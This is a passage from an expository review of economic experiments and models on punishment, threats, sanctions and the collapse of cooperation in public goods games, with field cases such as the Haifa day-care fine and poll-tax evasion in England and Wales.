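Herrmann and colleagues tested punishment at a ratio of three, meaning that each token spent on punishing took three from the target. In 16 participant pools, 1,120 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in fixed groups. Punishment raised average contributions in 11 pools, in some cases only weakly, and made no significant difference in the other five.

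| Participant pool | Average without punishment | Average with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Herrmann and colleagues traced most of the difference to antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of players who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in Muscat and Athens players punished high contributors about as harshly as free-riders. Pools with more antisocial punishment contributed less, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Within a pool, each additional point of antisocial punishment in a group was associated with about 1.3 fewer tokens contributed in later rounds, while each additional point aimed at free-riders was associated with about half a token more.

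Revenge is a likely motive for antisocial punishment, the punishment of high contributors. Players who had been punished in one round were more likely to punish high contributors in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but they could reasonably suspect the high contributors. Free-riders have less reason to contribute more when high contributors are punished too. Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where people trusted the law less and were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging.

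Competition can also change whom people punish. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* (Paál and Bereczkei, 2015) reports an experiment in which 80 people played a strongly competitive version of the game. Players punished one another to improve their own rank, with little regard for who had contributed, and contributions fell steadily.

In Herrmann and colleagues' experiments, contributions fell over time almost everywhere without punishment. With punishment, they held steady or rose in all 16 participant pools, including those where the average was no higher than without it. In Athens, for instance, players who could punish contributed little from the start and kept contributing about the same amount. Antisocial punishment therefore seems to have kept cooperation low without making it decline over time.

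The order of play may also explain part of the failure, because in most such comparisons the same people play the game both with and without punishment. In Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, contributions in Istanbul had averaged only 7.1 tokens with punishment. Gürdal, Torul and Yahşi (2023), in *The Seeds of Success*, ran the game there again but had each participant play just one version. Punishment now raised contributions significantly, and Gürdal and colleagues conclude that earlier experience without sanctions does harm. This is evidence of the hysteresis that Fehr and Gächter's sessions did not show. Groups may recover from a collapse more easily where people expect free-riders to be punished.

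### What punishment costs the group

Groups can contribute more and still earn less, because each act of punishment destroys tokens belonging to both the punisher and the punished. In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's game, players who could punish earned roughly 40 per cent less than players who could not. As free-riders contributed more, groups spent less on punishment and gained more from the pot. Fixed groups with punishment were earning more than fixed groups without it by round 4, and the same was true of reshuffled groups by round 9. In round 10 the advantage was about 20 per cent for fixed groups and 10 per cent for reshuffled ones.

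Stronger punishment paid for itself sooner in Nikiforakis and Normann's game. Groups with a ratio of four had caught up with the groups without punishment by round 4, and groups with a ratio of three by round 7. Groups with a ratio of two caught up only in the last two rounds, and groups with a ratio of one were still behind when the game ended.

Ten rounds may therefore be too short to judge punishment fairly. Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested this by comparing 10-round and 50-round games, which 207 people played in fixed groups of three. Each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished. According to Yong (2008), in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, players with punishment contributed 3.6 tokens more than players without it in the short game, but earned 4.7 tokens less per round. In the long game, they contributed 9.6 tokens more and earned about 3 more per round.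 Players who knew they had 50 rounds also gave more and punished less in the first ten rounds than players in the short game did. Average earnings fell sharply in round 50, so the approaching end of the game still affected players after 49 rounds of profitable cooperation.

In the long game, as in most of these experiments, players could not identify and retaliate against the people who punished them. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports a 30-round game with one version that allowed retaliation. In that version, players kept the same identification number throughout and saw who had punished whom. After each stage of punishment they could punish again, and the round continued until everybody stopped or ran out of tokens. Other groups played with a single, anonymous punishment stage or with no punishment. Each version had ten groups of four.

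| Version | Average contribution | Earnings per round, rounds 16–30 | Punishment points, rounds 1–15 | Punishment points, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.2 | 22.7 | – | – |
| One anonymous stage | 13.5 | 27.7 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Retaliation possible | 12.6 | 24.3 | 1.05 | 0.80 |

Contributions were about as high with retaliation as without it, but players kept punishing, so the savings that made punishment profitable in the long game hardly appeared. In the second half, their earnings were not significantly higher than those in groups without punishment. Two groups, whose feuds peaked between rounds 20 and 23, accounted for most of the waste. The experiment shows that a long game doesn't guarantee a benefit from punishment, though with only ten groups in each version it can't rule out a modest one.

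Retaliation can reduce cooperation as well as earnings. In an earlier experiment, Nikiforakis gave players a second punishment stage in which they could retaliate, and contributions fell significantly. Groups earned less than they would have without any punishment. In Engelmann and Nikiforakis's game, players punished free-riders less in the opening stage when others could retaliate, which suggests that some feared provoking them. Contributions did not collapse, but free-riders faced a weaker threat of punishment than the rules allowed.

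Outside the laboratory, punishment can also reduce what people can contribute later. *The effects of punishment in dynamic public-good games* (Rockenbach and Wolff, 2017) reports an experiment in which players carried their wealth from one round to the next, so they could not invest tokens they had lost to punishment. After 20 rounds, the nine groups with punishment were not significantly richer than the nine without. Where players punished low contributions heavily in round 1, the targets often retaliated at once and the group stayed poor. Groups that never used punishment against free-riders also did badly. The successful groups punished sparingly, and their free-riders did not retaliate. Rockenbach and Wolff found this pattern after the fact among a handful of groups, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups with and without punishment.

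In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, game length, the MPCR and the price of punishment. This let them study how the features combine, which experiments that change one at a time can't show. They ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants, and matched each version that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical one that didn't. In the main wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the endowment. The gain was small compared with Fehr and Gächter's, but these players contributed so much without punishment that there was less free-riding to prevent.

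Alsobay and colleagues compared earnings across these different games on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. Punishment lowered the average from 0.71 to 0.63. A second wave repeated each of 20 new comparisons 8 to 12 times. In that wave, the effect of punishment ranged from a 44 per cent fall in one setting to a 29 per cent rise in another.

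MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) reports that whether players could chat was the best predictor of how punishment affected earnings, about three times as important as any other feature. Being able to chat also changed how much a longer game improved the effect of punishment. The long-run gains in Gächter, Renner and Sefton's experiment may therefore not carry over to groups with different opportunities to talk.

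### Moving to the group that punishes

In all these experiments, the researchers decided who could punish. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) instead let players choose, at the start of each round, between a group with sanctions and a group without. The 84 participants formed seven populations of 12 and played 30 rounds. Members of the group with sanctions could spend one token to take three tokens from someone or give someone one, so the experiment tested punishment and reward together. Everyone saw how both groups had done. Researchers have since run a version of this experiment with language models.

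Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, give the original results beside their own. In the original experiment, only 36.9 per cent of players chose sanctions at first, and they earned less than the others, 39.2 tokens against 44.3. By the last round, 92.9 per cent had chosen sanctions. These players contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while the few who still played without sanctions contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

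Cooperative people may have moved first, which would have made sanctions look more effective than they were. But self-selection can't explain the final result, because by then nearly everyone had joined the group with sanctions, including most of those who had started in the other group. Contributing was also less rewarding than in the four-player games. The experimenters multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 whatever its size, so in a group of 11 a player got back only about 0.15 of each token contributed.

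Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five of the laboratories met all the criteria for replication that the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 63.9 per cent of players had chosen sanctions by the end, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the players who chose sanctions did not earn significantly more in the last round than those who did not. Valencia met the criteria, but its players contributed only 10.7 tokens at the end, and they took about ten rounds to earn more with sanctions than without, twice as long as elsewhere.

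In the original experiment, only about 22 per cent of players who gave 15 tokens or more punished low contributors, and in the replications the share ranged from 16 to 30 per cent. The rest were second-order free-riders, who contributed but left the punishing to others. A population can evidently reach almost full cooperation even when only a minority of contributors punish.

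## Evidence from threats that were hidden, empty or withdrawn

The threat of punishment can keep people contributing for at least ten rounds even if they never see anyone punished. The effects of a failed threat are harder to study because an unpunished violation can weaken cooperation in several ways at once. Suppose one member of a four-player group keeps all 20 tokens and nobody reacts. The others may expect a smaller penalty for doing the same. They have also learned that their group includes a free-rider, which alone gives conditional cooperators a reason to give less. And they may decide that contributing was never required, so keeping the tokens no longer feels like breaking a rule.

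Which of these causes is at work matters because contributions should recover once punishment returns if players have only stopped expecting a penalty, but punishment may not be enough if they think less of each other or of the rule. Most of the evidence doesn't separate the causes, though a few experiments hold one or two of them fixed.

### Punishment that players could not see

In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) separated the expectation of punishment from the experience of it. The 132 students from the Boston area each had 20 tokens and played in groups of four, which a computer reshuffled every round. The MPCR was 0.4, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. In one version, players learned after every round how much punishment they had received. In the other, they saw only a single total after ten rounds, then played ten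 more.

Players contributed about 12.3 tokens a round when punishment was hidden and 8.2 when it was visible. Contributions held roughly steady in both versions. Hiding punishment probably didn't cause the difference, because the gap was already there in round 1, before anyone could have been punished. Also, only two sessions used visible punishment, and contributions in one of them were similar to those in a hidden-punishment session held the same day. The safer conclusion is that hidden punishment worked no worse than visible punishment. Fudenberg and Pathak cite an experiment by Vyrastekova and colleagues that found the same in fixed groups.

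Fudenberg and Pathak estimate that a player who gave ten tokens less than their groupmates lost about 13 tokens to hidden punishment, more than twice the 6 tokens they gained by giving less. Free-riders did not see these losses at the time. After players saw their totals, contributions over the next ten rounds followed much the same path as before, which suggests that players had already guessed roughly how much punishment to expect.

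Until the totals appeared, players saw the same information whether or not anyone had punished them. If the experimenters had secretly discarded the punishment, players presumably would have contributed the same amounts. An empty threat can therefore work as well as a real one until somebody learns the outcome. The experiment can't show what players would have done on learning that free-riders had lost nothing, because the totals confirmed that the punishment was real.

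In *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, Sousa (2010) studied punishment that often failed to take effect. It did not promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely and free-riders often escaped, and Sousa concludes that people fear punishment only if somebody carries it out. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Pathak's result, because their players knew that every deduction would count in the end. Unreliable enforcement also lowers the expected penalty, even before players see any free-riders escape. If each token spent on punishment takes three from the target, but only one time in three, it takes one token on average, and Nikiforakis and Normann found that a one-to-one ratio was too weak to stop contributions from falling. Sousa's players may have responded to the low odds, to seeing free-riders escape, or to both.

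### Threats larger than the punishment

Masclet, Noussair and Villeval (2013), in *Threat and Punishment in Public Good Experiments*, let players threaten punishments without having to carry them out. The 200 participants, students in Rennes, played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. In the version with threats, each player began the round by stating how many punishment points, from 0 to 10, they would assign for each possible contribution from 0 to 20. Groupmates saw the combined threats before contributing. In another version, players could also see afterwards how far each groupmate's punishment of others differed from the threats, and could then punish again.

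Each token spent on punishment took two tokens from the target in the "strong" condition and one in the "weak" condition.

| Version | Average contribution, strong | Average contribution, weak | Earnings per round, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment without announced threats | 16.05 | 10.07 | 25.84 |
| Announced threats | 18.19 | 11.51 | 25.47 |
| Announced threats, with bluffs visible and punishable | 15.95 | 8.86 | 23.20 |

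When punishment was strong, announcing threats raised contributions by about two tokens, a difference of borderline significance (p = 0.06). Players threatened far more punishment than they delivered. When someone gave at least 14 tokens less than the group average, each groupmate had threatened about eight points of punishment but delivered about four. Even that reduced punishment took away roughly 24 tokens in all, while holding back 14 to 20 tokens gains a player only 8 to 12, so players who tested the threats usually ended up worse off.

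Most of the exaggeration stayed hidden, because players did not learn how much punishment their groupmates had received. In a version where they could see it, players punished people who had failed to carry out their threats, and those people threatened less in the next round. Contributions were then no higher than without threats. Exposing the bluffs may have weakened their effect, but players also issued milder threats because bluffing now drew punishment, and milder threats alone could explain the lower contributions. Cooperation did not collapse, since real punishment still supported an average contribution of about 16 tokens.

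Threats in the weak condition were closer to empty, because punishment at that price does little to deter free-riding. Players who could announce threats contributed more than those who could not during the first ten rounds, again with borderline significance (p = 0.07), but not afterwards. The threats may have made up for weak punishment at first, but the evidence is slim.

Announcing threats raised the penalty players expected, but it also showed them what their groupmates wanted. The instructions described the points as a measure of disapproval, and just over half of the threat schedules in the strong condition included a punishment for giving 19 tokens out of 20. Masclet and colleagues think players used threats partly to agree on how much to contribute. Their design therefore can't separate fear of a larger penalty from a clearer understanding of the rule.

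### What people expect of one another once a sanction ends

When an experimenter openly withdraws a sanction, the people who faced it no longer expect a penalty, and neither do people who never faced one. If the two groups then behave differently, the expected penalty can't explain the difference, so the sanction must have had some other effect that lasted after it was withdrawn.

In three experiments reported in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) found that participants who had experienced a sanction trusted their groupmates less than participants who had not. Their explanation is that someone who contributes under threat may be generous or may only be avoiding the penalty, so their groupmates have less reason to expect contributions from them later. The sanction also undermined cooperation among participants whose trust had been high to begin with.

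Participants in Mulder and colleagues' experiments received no feedback about what others had contributed, according to Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas*. They therefore couldn't see whether free-riders escaped punishment before the experimenters withdrew the sanction. Their loss of trust can't have come from seeing free-riders go unpunished, or from learning that others had defected. The experiments thus isolate a change in what people believe about each other's motives, but that change had a limited effect on behaviour. Chen and colleagues point out that, overall, participants who had lost the sanction cooperated no less than those who had never had one.

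Chen and colleagues suspected that feedback would make the damage worse. They had 160 students in Hong Kong play five rounds with a sanction and five without, and showed them everyone's contributions after each round. In the punishment version, anyone who gave fewer than 5 of their 10 points lost 6. In other groups, the highest contributor got a bonus instead. After the sanctions ended, cooperation fell below the level in groups that had never had them.

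Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) could not reproduce this with punishment alone. They registered their prediction in advance and ran a similar experiment with 200 people in Japan, who played in fixed groups of four with an MPCR of 0.5. In half of the groups, during the first five rounds, anyone who gave fewer than 10 of their 20 points automatically lost 12 points.

| Groups | Average, rounds 1–5 | Average, rounds 6–10 |
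|---|---|---|
| Penalty, then none | 14.12 | 7.67 |
| Never a penalty | 8.51 | 5.72 |

Contributions fell steeply when the penalty ended, but stayed slightly, though not significantly, above those of groups that had never had it. An earlier experiment by the same researchers had also found no lasting harm. Mizuno and Shimizu suggest that punishment may also strengthen a norm against free-riding, which would offset the loss of trust. They also note that their comparison groups contributed less than Chen and colleagues', which left less room for a decline.

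Contributions probably halved in three or four rounds after the penalty ended. In the first round without it, players gave about 10 points, about 30 per cent less than their earlier average. Over the other four rounds they averaged about 7, or half the earlier level. This halving time is close to the limit of four rounds for the reshuffled groups in Fehr and Gächter's sessions, where players also heard an announcement that punishment had ended.

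Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions*, isolated the effect of beliefs about other people more directly. Their four main experiments had 2,423 participants. In the basic design, people played one round with a sanction and one without, and did not learn any results in between. Some read that the researchers had removed the sanction because they trusted most people to invest enough, some read that the researchers did not trust most people to do so, and some received no explanation.

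Contributions were 25 per cent higher on average when the researchers expressed trust than when they gave no reason for removing the sanction. Nobody faced a penalty after the removal or had seen anyone defect, so neither penalties nor observed defection can explain the difference. People who read the message of distrust gave about as much as those who received no explanation, apparently because people who lose a sanction already expect others to stop contributing.

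Participants may also have taken the message of trust as a request to contribute. In a further experiment by Posten and colleagues, the participant with the power to punish decided to remove punishment, and the message still raised contributions. That makes it less likely that people were only trying to please the researchers, although they may still have felt that someone in charge was asking them to cooperate.

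### A fine that increased lateness

Introducing a sanction can change beliefs as well. *The Signalling Power of Sanctions in Collective Action Problems* (van der Weele, 2007) models a government that knows better than its citizens how many of them are selfish. If the government introduces a sanction, citizens may infer that selfish people are common and trust each other less. In the best-known field study of a sanction that backfired, people may have made a similar inference about the authority rather than about each other.

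In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and the contract did not mention what would happen if parents came late. At the start of week 5, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, then worth about $2.70, for arriving more than ten minutes late. They cancelled it at the start of week 17 without explanation. The other four centres never had a fine.

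| Weeks | Late pickups per centre per week, six centres with the fine | Late pickups per centre per week, four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, rest of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups fell to 6.5 per centre in the first week of the fine, a drop that may be due to chance. By the fourth week they had risen to 17.2, more than double the original level. They stayed high for the four weeks after the fine ended.

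Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations, which correspond closely to the three causes of collapse. One is that the fine lowered the worst penalty parents expected. In their model, a strict owner can expel a child, while a mild owner can only charge a fine. Parents don't know which kind of owner they have, so they avoid coming late too often. When the owner introduces a fine, parents conclude that she is mild. Coming late is worth more to them than 10 shekels, so they do it as much as they like. They still think she is mild after she cancels the fine. If this is right, parents had been limiting their lateness because of a threat that was never stated or tested, and the fine convinced them that the owner would not carry it out.

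Lateness may also have sustained itself once it became common. A teacher who is already staying late with several children loses little by staying with one more, so each parent has less reason to hurry when others are late. This could happen regardless of why parents first began to come late.

The explanation in the paper's title is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, but felt free to buy it once the fine put a price on it. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add that people go on treating such a service as a commodity even when its price falls to zero.

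The day-care data don't show which explanation is right. Lateness rose gradually, as it would if parents were testing how much the centres would tolerate, but a new habit could spread just as gradually. Gneezy and Rustichini find some support for a change in meaning in another of their experiments, in which people answered questions from an IQ test. Participants promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered nothing per answer. No participant faced a penalty or saw others defect, so this experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of meaning, but it tested rewards rather than punishments.

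The ten-shekel fine was also small, less than the cost of an hour's babysitting. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Researchers have since tested whether language models respond to fines in the same way.

### Tax evasion during and after the poll tax

In 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government replaced the local property tax in England and Wales with a poll tax, a flat charge on each adult. Many people thought it unfair, and a protest campaign urged them not to pay. A property tax replaced it in 1993. In *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, Besley, Jensen and Persson (2023) measured evasion in 346 local councils from 1980 to 2009 as the share of tax due that each council failed to collect.

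Evasion averaged just under 3 per cent before the poll tax and rose abruptly to between 10 and 15 per cent while it was in force. It averaged 6.3 per cent in the first two years after abolition, so at least half of the increase had disappeared. The rest took much longer to disappear, and in 2002 the councils where evasion had risen most still had significantly more of it than the others, although the two groups had looked similar before 1990. Besley and colleagues estimate the total revenue lost at between £3.9 billion and £5.5 billion in 2009 prices, about half of it after the poll tax ended.

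They explain the slow recovery with a model in which people care about their reputations. Evading tax is embarrassing if the neighbours find out, but less so when many others are doing it. People learn how common evasion is only after a delay, so high evasion in one year encourages evasion in the next. After a temporary shock, evasion in year $t$ is

$$\lambda_t = \hat\lambda + \beta\alpha^t,$$

where $\hat\lambda$ is the normal level, $\beta$ is the size of the initial jump and $\alpha$ is the share of the excess that carries over from one year to the next. If reputation did not matter, $\alpha$ would be zero and evasion would return to normal as soon as the poll tax ended. If $\alpha$ were 0.7, for example, the excess would halve about every two years, and 4 per cent of it would remain after nine.

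In this account, people began evading the tax because their view of the rule had changed, and they continued because others were evading it too. Weak enforcement is the obvious alternative explanation. John Major, who succeeded Thatcher as prime minister, called the poll tax "uncollectible", and so many people refused to pay that many must have seen the threat of prosecution fail. VoxEU's *Norms of tax compliance*, a summary of the research, accepts that people may have refused to pay at first because they expected lax enforcement, but argues that they could not plausibly have expected the same under the new tax.

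Besley and colleagues found that after 1993, councils with high and low poll-tax evasion issued about as many court summonses for each payment reminder. The same councils also collected taxes from businesses, and business evasion did not differ between them. Because these figures measure how councils enforced the tax, they rule out differences in actual enforcement more convincingly than differences in the penalty residents expected. Someone who had avoided paying for three years may have concluded that the council could not pursue everybody, and might have gone on believing it under the new tax.

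### How long the damage lasts

None of these studies timed what happens when everyone believes a threat and then sees the first free-rider go unpunished, but they do give timescales for related changes.

| Case | What changed | Speed of decline | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Japan | Experimenters announced the end of a penalty | Contributions halved in about three or four rounds | Not tested |
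| Day-care centres in Haifa | Centres introduced a small fine | Lateness doubled within four weeks | None in the four weeks after the fine ended |
| Councils in England and Wales | An unpopular tax replaced an accepted one | Evasion at least tripled during the three years of the tax | At least half within two years, but some effects lasted about ten |

The field studies provide better evidence of hysteresis than the laboratory does. Groups in Fehr and Gächter's sessions recovered quickly once they could punish, and Mizuno and Shimizu's players were no worse off after losing a penalty than if they had never had one. Chen and colleagues' result does point to hysteresis, as does the experiment in Istanbul, from which Gürdal and colleagues concluded that earlier play without sanctions does harm. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*,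 also found that having a sanctioning system made people more pessimistic about what their group could achieve. They suggest that such a system creates a need for itself and can have irreversible consequences, although their evidence concerns attitudes more than contributions.

One reason for the difference may be that experimenters can restore the old conditions more completely. When they announce that punishment is back, everyone knows at once that it will work as before. The centres in Haifa cancelled the fine, but parents may have learned from it that nothing worse would happen. If so, cancelling it did not bring back their earlier uncertainty about the penalty. An authority in that position would probably need a stronger threat than the original one to get the same behaviour back.

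The poll tax suggests a slower recovery rather than a permanent change. In Besley and colleagues' model, evasion moves back towards a single long-run level after any temporary shock. Lateness in Haifa might also have declined if the study had run for more than four weeks after the fine ended. The rise in poll-tax evasion might have looked permanent too if the data had ended in 1994, when evasion was twice its old level.

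## Models of tipping and of its speed

The recursion for conditional cooperators has no tipping point, but punishment can create one. While enough people punish, free-riders lose more than they gain and become rarer. Below a certain share of punishers, free-riding becomes profitable, and increasingly so as the remaining punishers give up. Models show where this threshold lies and how a group can drift towards it while everyone still contributes in full. They are less informative about speed because few measure time in units comparable to the rounds of a real game.

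### How many punishers it takes

In the four-player game, a player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12. Suppose that some players, the punishers, assign two points to every free-rider, which costs them two tokens and takes six from the target. If a share $z$ of the population are punishers and a computer forms groups at random, a free-rider meets $3z$ punishers on average and expects to lose $18z$ tokens. Free-riding stops paying when

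$$z > \frac{12}{3 \times 6} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The payoffs in Sasaki and Uchida (2013), *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, give the general rule. If groups have $n$ members, each contribution is $c$, the pot grows by a factor $r$ and every punisher takes $\beta$ from every free-rider, the share needed is

$$z^* = \frac{\sigma}{\beta(n-1)}, \qquad \sigma = c\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right),$$

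where $\sigma$ is what a player saves by not contributing. Harsher punishers can make up for missing ones, as the four-player game shows.

| Points each punisher assigns | Tokens taken from the free-rider | Share of punishers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Even 100% is too few |
| 2 | 6 | 67% |
| 3 | 9 | 44% |
| 4 | 12 | 33% |
| 10 | 30 | 13% |

These are averages, and a free-rider can do better by chance. When exactly two thirds of the population punish with two points each, a free-rider meets fewer than two punishers in 26 per cent of rounds and profits in those rounds. The averages don't apply in a fixed group, where a free-rider faces the same people every round. Three punishers take 18 tokens from a free-rider, but if one stops punishing, the loss falls to 12 and free-riding breaks even.

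In larger groups, a smaller share of punishers can be enough to deter free-riding, because each free-rider faces more potential punishers. In an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, players could choose a group with sanctions, and they reached almost full cooperation although only about 22 per cent of high contributors punished. In a group of 11 with the experiment's multiplier of 1.6, a free-rider gains about 17 tokens. If 22 per cent of the other ten players punish, they can cancel that gain by taking about eight tokens each.

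The experiment in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* had a threshold of this kind built in. No single member could punish a free-rider enough to deter free-riding, so members had to punish together. The groups had ten members because pilot groups of five seldom contained a free-rider to punish.

Once two thirds of the population are punishers, free-riding earns no more than contributing without punishing. Punishers need a larger share to earn as much as free-riders, because they also pay to punish. In a population of only punishers and free-riders, the break-even share in the four-player game is 75 per cent. At that share, a free-rider loses 13.5 tokens to punishment, while a punisher gives up 12 tokens by contributing and 1.5 by punishing.

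### How punishers can disappear unnoticed

*The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use* (Sethi and Somanathan, 1996) models a community that shares a resource such as a fishery. Defectors take too much. Cooperators and enforcers both limit what they take, but only enforcers sanction defectors, which reduces their own payoff. Behaviour that earns more than average becomes more common and behaviour that earns less becomes rarer, a rule known as replicator dynamics.

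The community can settle into universal defection. If sanctions are severe enough, it can also settle into a state without defectors, with enough enforcers to keep them out. With no defectors to punish, cooperators and enforcers earn the same, as in Sigmund's example of second-order free-riding, so their proportions can drift. In the four-player game, a population in which everyone punishes and one in which 70 per cent punish would both contribute 20 tokens a round, but the second is close to having too few punishers to keep defectors out.

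Apart from chance, punishers lose ground only when somebody free-rides. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the shares of non-punishing contributors, free-riders and punishers, and punishing one free-rider costs $\gamma$, then Sasaki and Uchida's payoffs imply

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{z}{x} = -\gamma(n-1)\,y.$$

The right-hand side is zero when nobody free-rides and negative when anybody does. Each outbreak of free-riding therefore slightly lowers the ratio of punishers to non-punishers, even when punishers stop the outbreak, and nothing in this equation raises the ratio again.

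Suppose that 90 per cent of a population punish free-riders, and that each outbreak of free-riding cuts the ratio of punishers to non-punishers by a tenth. The first outbreak lowers the punishers' share to 89 per cent. After 14 outbreaks the share is 67.3 per cent, still just enough to stop free-riding from spreading, and free-riders have died out every time. The fifteenth outbreak lowers the share to 65 per cent, and the next free-riders spread. The only warning might be that free-riders take longer to disappear near the threshold, because the penalty there barely exceeds the gain from free-riding.

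The collapse should start slowly. When 65 per cent of the population punishes, a free-rider earns only 0.3 tokens a round more than a contributor who doesn't punish. This advantage grows to 3 tokens when half the population punishes and 12 when nobody does. The number of rounds the collapse takes depends on how readily people copy those who earn more, which the equations don't specify.

Modellers disagree about whether such a collapse is inevitable. In Sasaki and Uchida's model, cooperation always collapses if defectors occasionally reappear. Sethi and Somanathan reach the same result when only defectors reappear, but find that cooperation can last if new enforcers and cooperators also keep appearing, for some values of the costs and penalties. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether a population has a source of new punishers, such as upbringing or the anger that Fehr and Gächter's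 participants reported.

*Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (2024) includes a version of its model in which punishers lose a fixed amount of payoff even when there is nobody to punish, as they might from monitoring others. Defection then takes over from every starting mixture of the three types, even when punishment is strong.

Other arrangements protect the people who enforce the rules. Sasaki and Uchida also studied contributors who shut free-riders out of the pot instead of fining them. In the four-player game, excluding one free-rider would raise each contributor's earnings from 24 tokens to 32, less the cost of exclusion. If exclusion is cheap and reliable, occasional free-riders help to keep excluders in the population, whereas they gradually reduce the number of punishers. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment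 under institutional interventions*, simulated an institution that could subsidise different types of player on a grid of 10,000 players. Subsidising those who punished or rewarded others raised cooperation substantially, but subsidising those who only cooperated made almost no difference.

Sethi and Somanathan's model also produces hysteresis, meaning that restoring the original conditions may not reverse a collapse. Suppose that 70 per cent of a population punish and the rest contribute without punishing. If the penalty from each punisher drops from six tokens to five, the share of punishers needed to deter free-riding rises to 80 per cent, and free-riders spread. Restoring the six-token penalty later will not help if too few punishers are left. Fehr and Gächter's groups recovered from a collapse once they were able to punish because they still had members willing to do so, whereas the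 model's population no longer has enough of them.

### How fast a belief in punishment falls

Players in these models respond to what each kind of behaviour earns. Real players also respond to their expectations, which can change after a single event. Suppose the full penalty is 24 tokens, twice what a free-rider gains. A player then expects to profit from free-riding once they think the chance of punishment is below 0.5.

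A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe the player's belief. It has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which work like counts of punished and unpunished violations. The expected chance of punishment is $a/(a+b)$. Each punished violation the player sees adds one to $a$ and each unpunished one adds one to $b$, so after $k$ unpunished violations in a row the expected chance is

$$\frac{a}{a+b+k}.$$

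A player with a Beta(9, 1) belief starts by expecting punishment 90 per cent of the time. Eight unpunished violations lower this to 9/18, or 0.5, and a ninth makes free-riding worthwhile. A player with a Beta(0.9, 0.1) belief also starts at 90 per cent, but a single unpunished violation lowers this to 0.9/2, or 0.45. The first player's belief changes more slowly because it rests on more evidence, which the sum $a+b$ measures.

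| Evidence behind a 90% expectation ($a+b$) | Expectation after one unpunished violation | After two | Violations until free-riding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 41 |

Visible punishment gives people evidence about enforcement. If the player with the Beta(0.9, 0.1) belief sees nine violations, eight of them punished, the belief becomes Beta(8.9, 1.1), almost as firm as the first player's. Years of perfect compliance add nothing to either count. An untested deterrent may therefore rest on a fragile belief, unless people have other reasons for confidence, such as what others have told them or what they have seen in other groups.

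In the example, players assume that the chance of punishment is constant. A player who suspects that enforcement might stop altogether can lose confidence much faster. Suppose a player knows that punishers normally respond to 90 per cent of violations, but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that they have all quit. One unpunished violation raises that 5 per cent to 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 84 per cent. The expected chance of punishment falls from 86 per cent to 59 per cent and then to 14 per cent. Two unpunished violations have this effect however long the earlier record of punishment, because the player now thinks the record is out of date.

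People may also discount old evidence from habit. Fischbacher and Gächter's players gave the latest round a weight of about 0.4 when they predicted one another's contributions. If people revised their expectations of punishment in the same way, someone who put the chance of punishment at 90 per cent would lower it to 54 per cent after one unpunished violation and 32 per cent after a second. This is an extrapolation, because the weight comes from beliefs about contributions.

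The number of violations can also differ from the number of rounds. In a large population where everyone sees everything, nine people might free-ride in the same round, and even the Beta(9, 1) belief would fall below 0.5 before the next round.

### From one defector to many

Players with different beliefs stop contributing at different times, and each one who stops can set off another. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, analysed such chains using the example of a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they will join. Rioting gets safer as the crowd grows, because the police can arrest only so many people. In a public goods game, a player's threshold would be the number of free-riders that makes them stop contributing.

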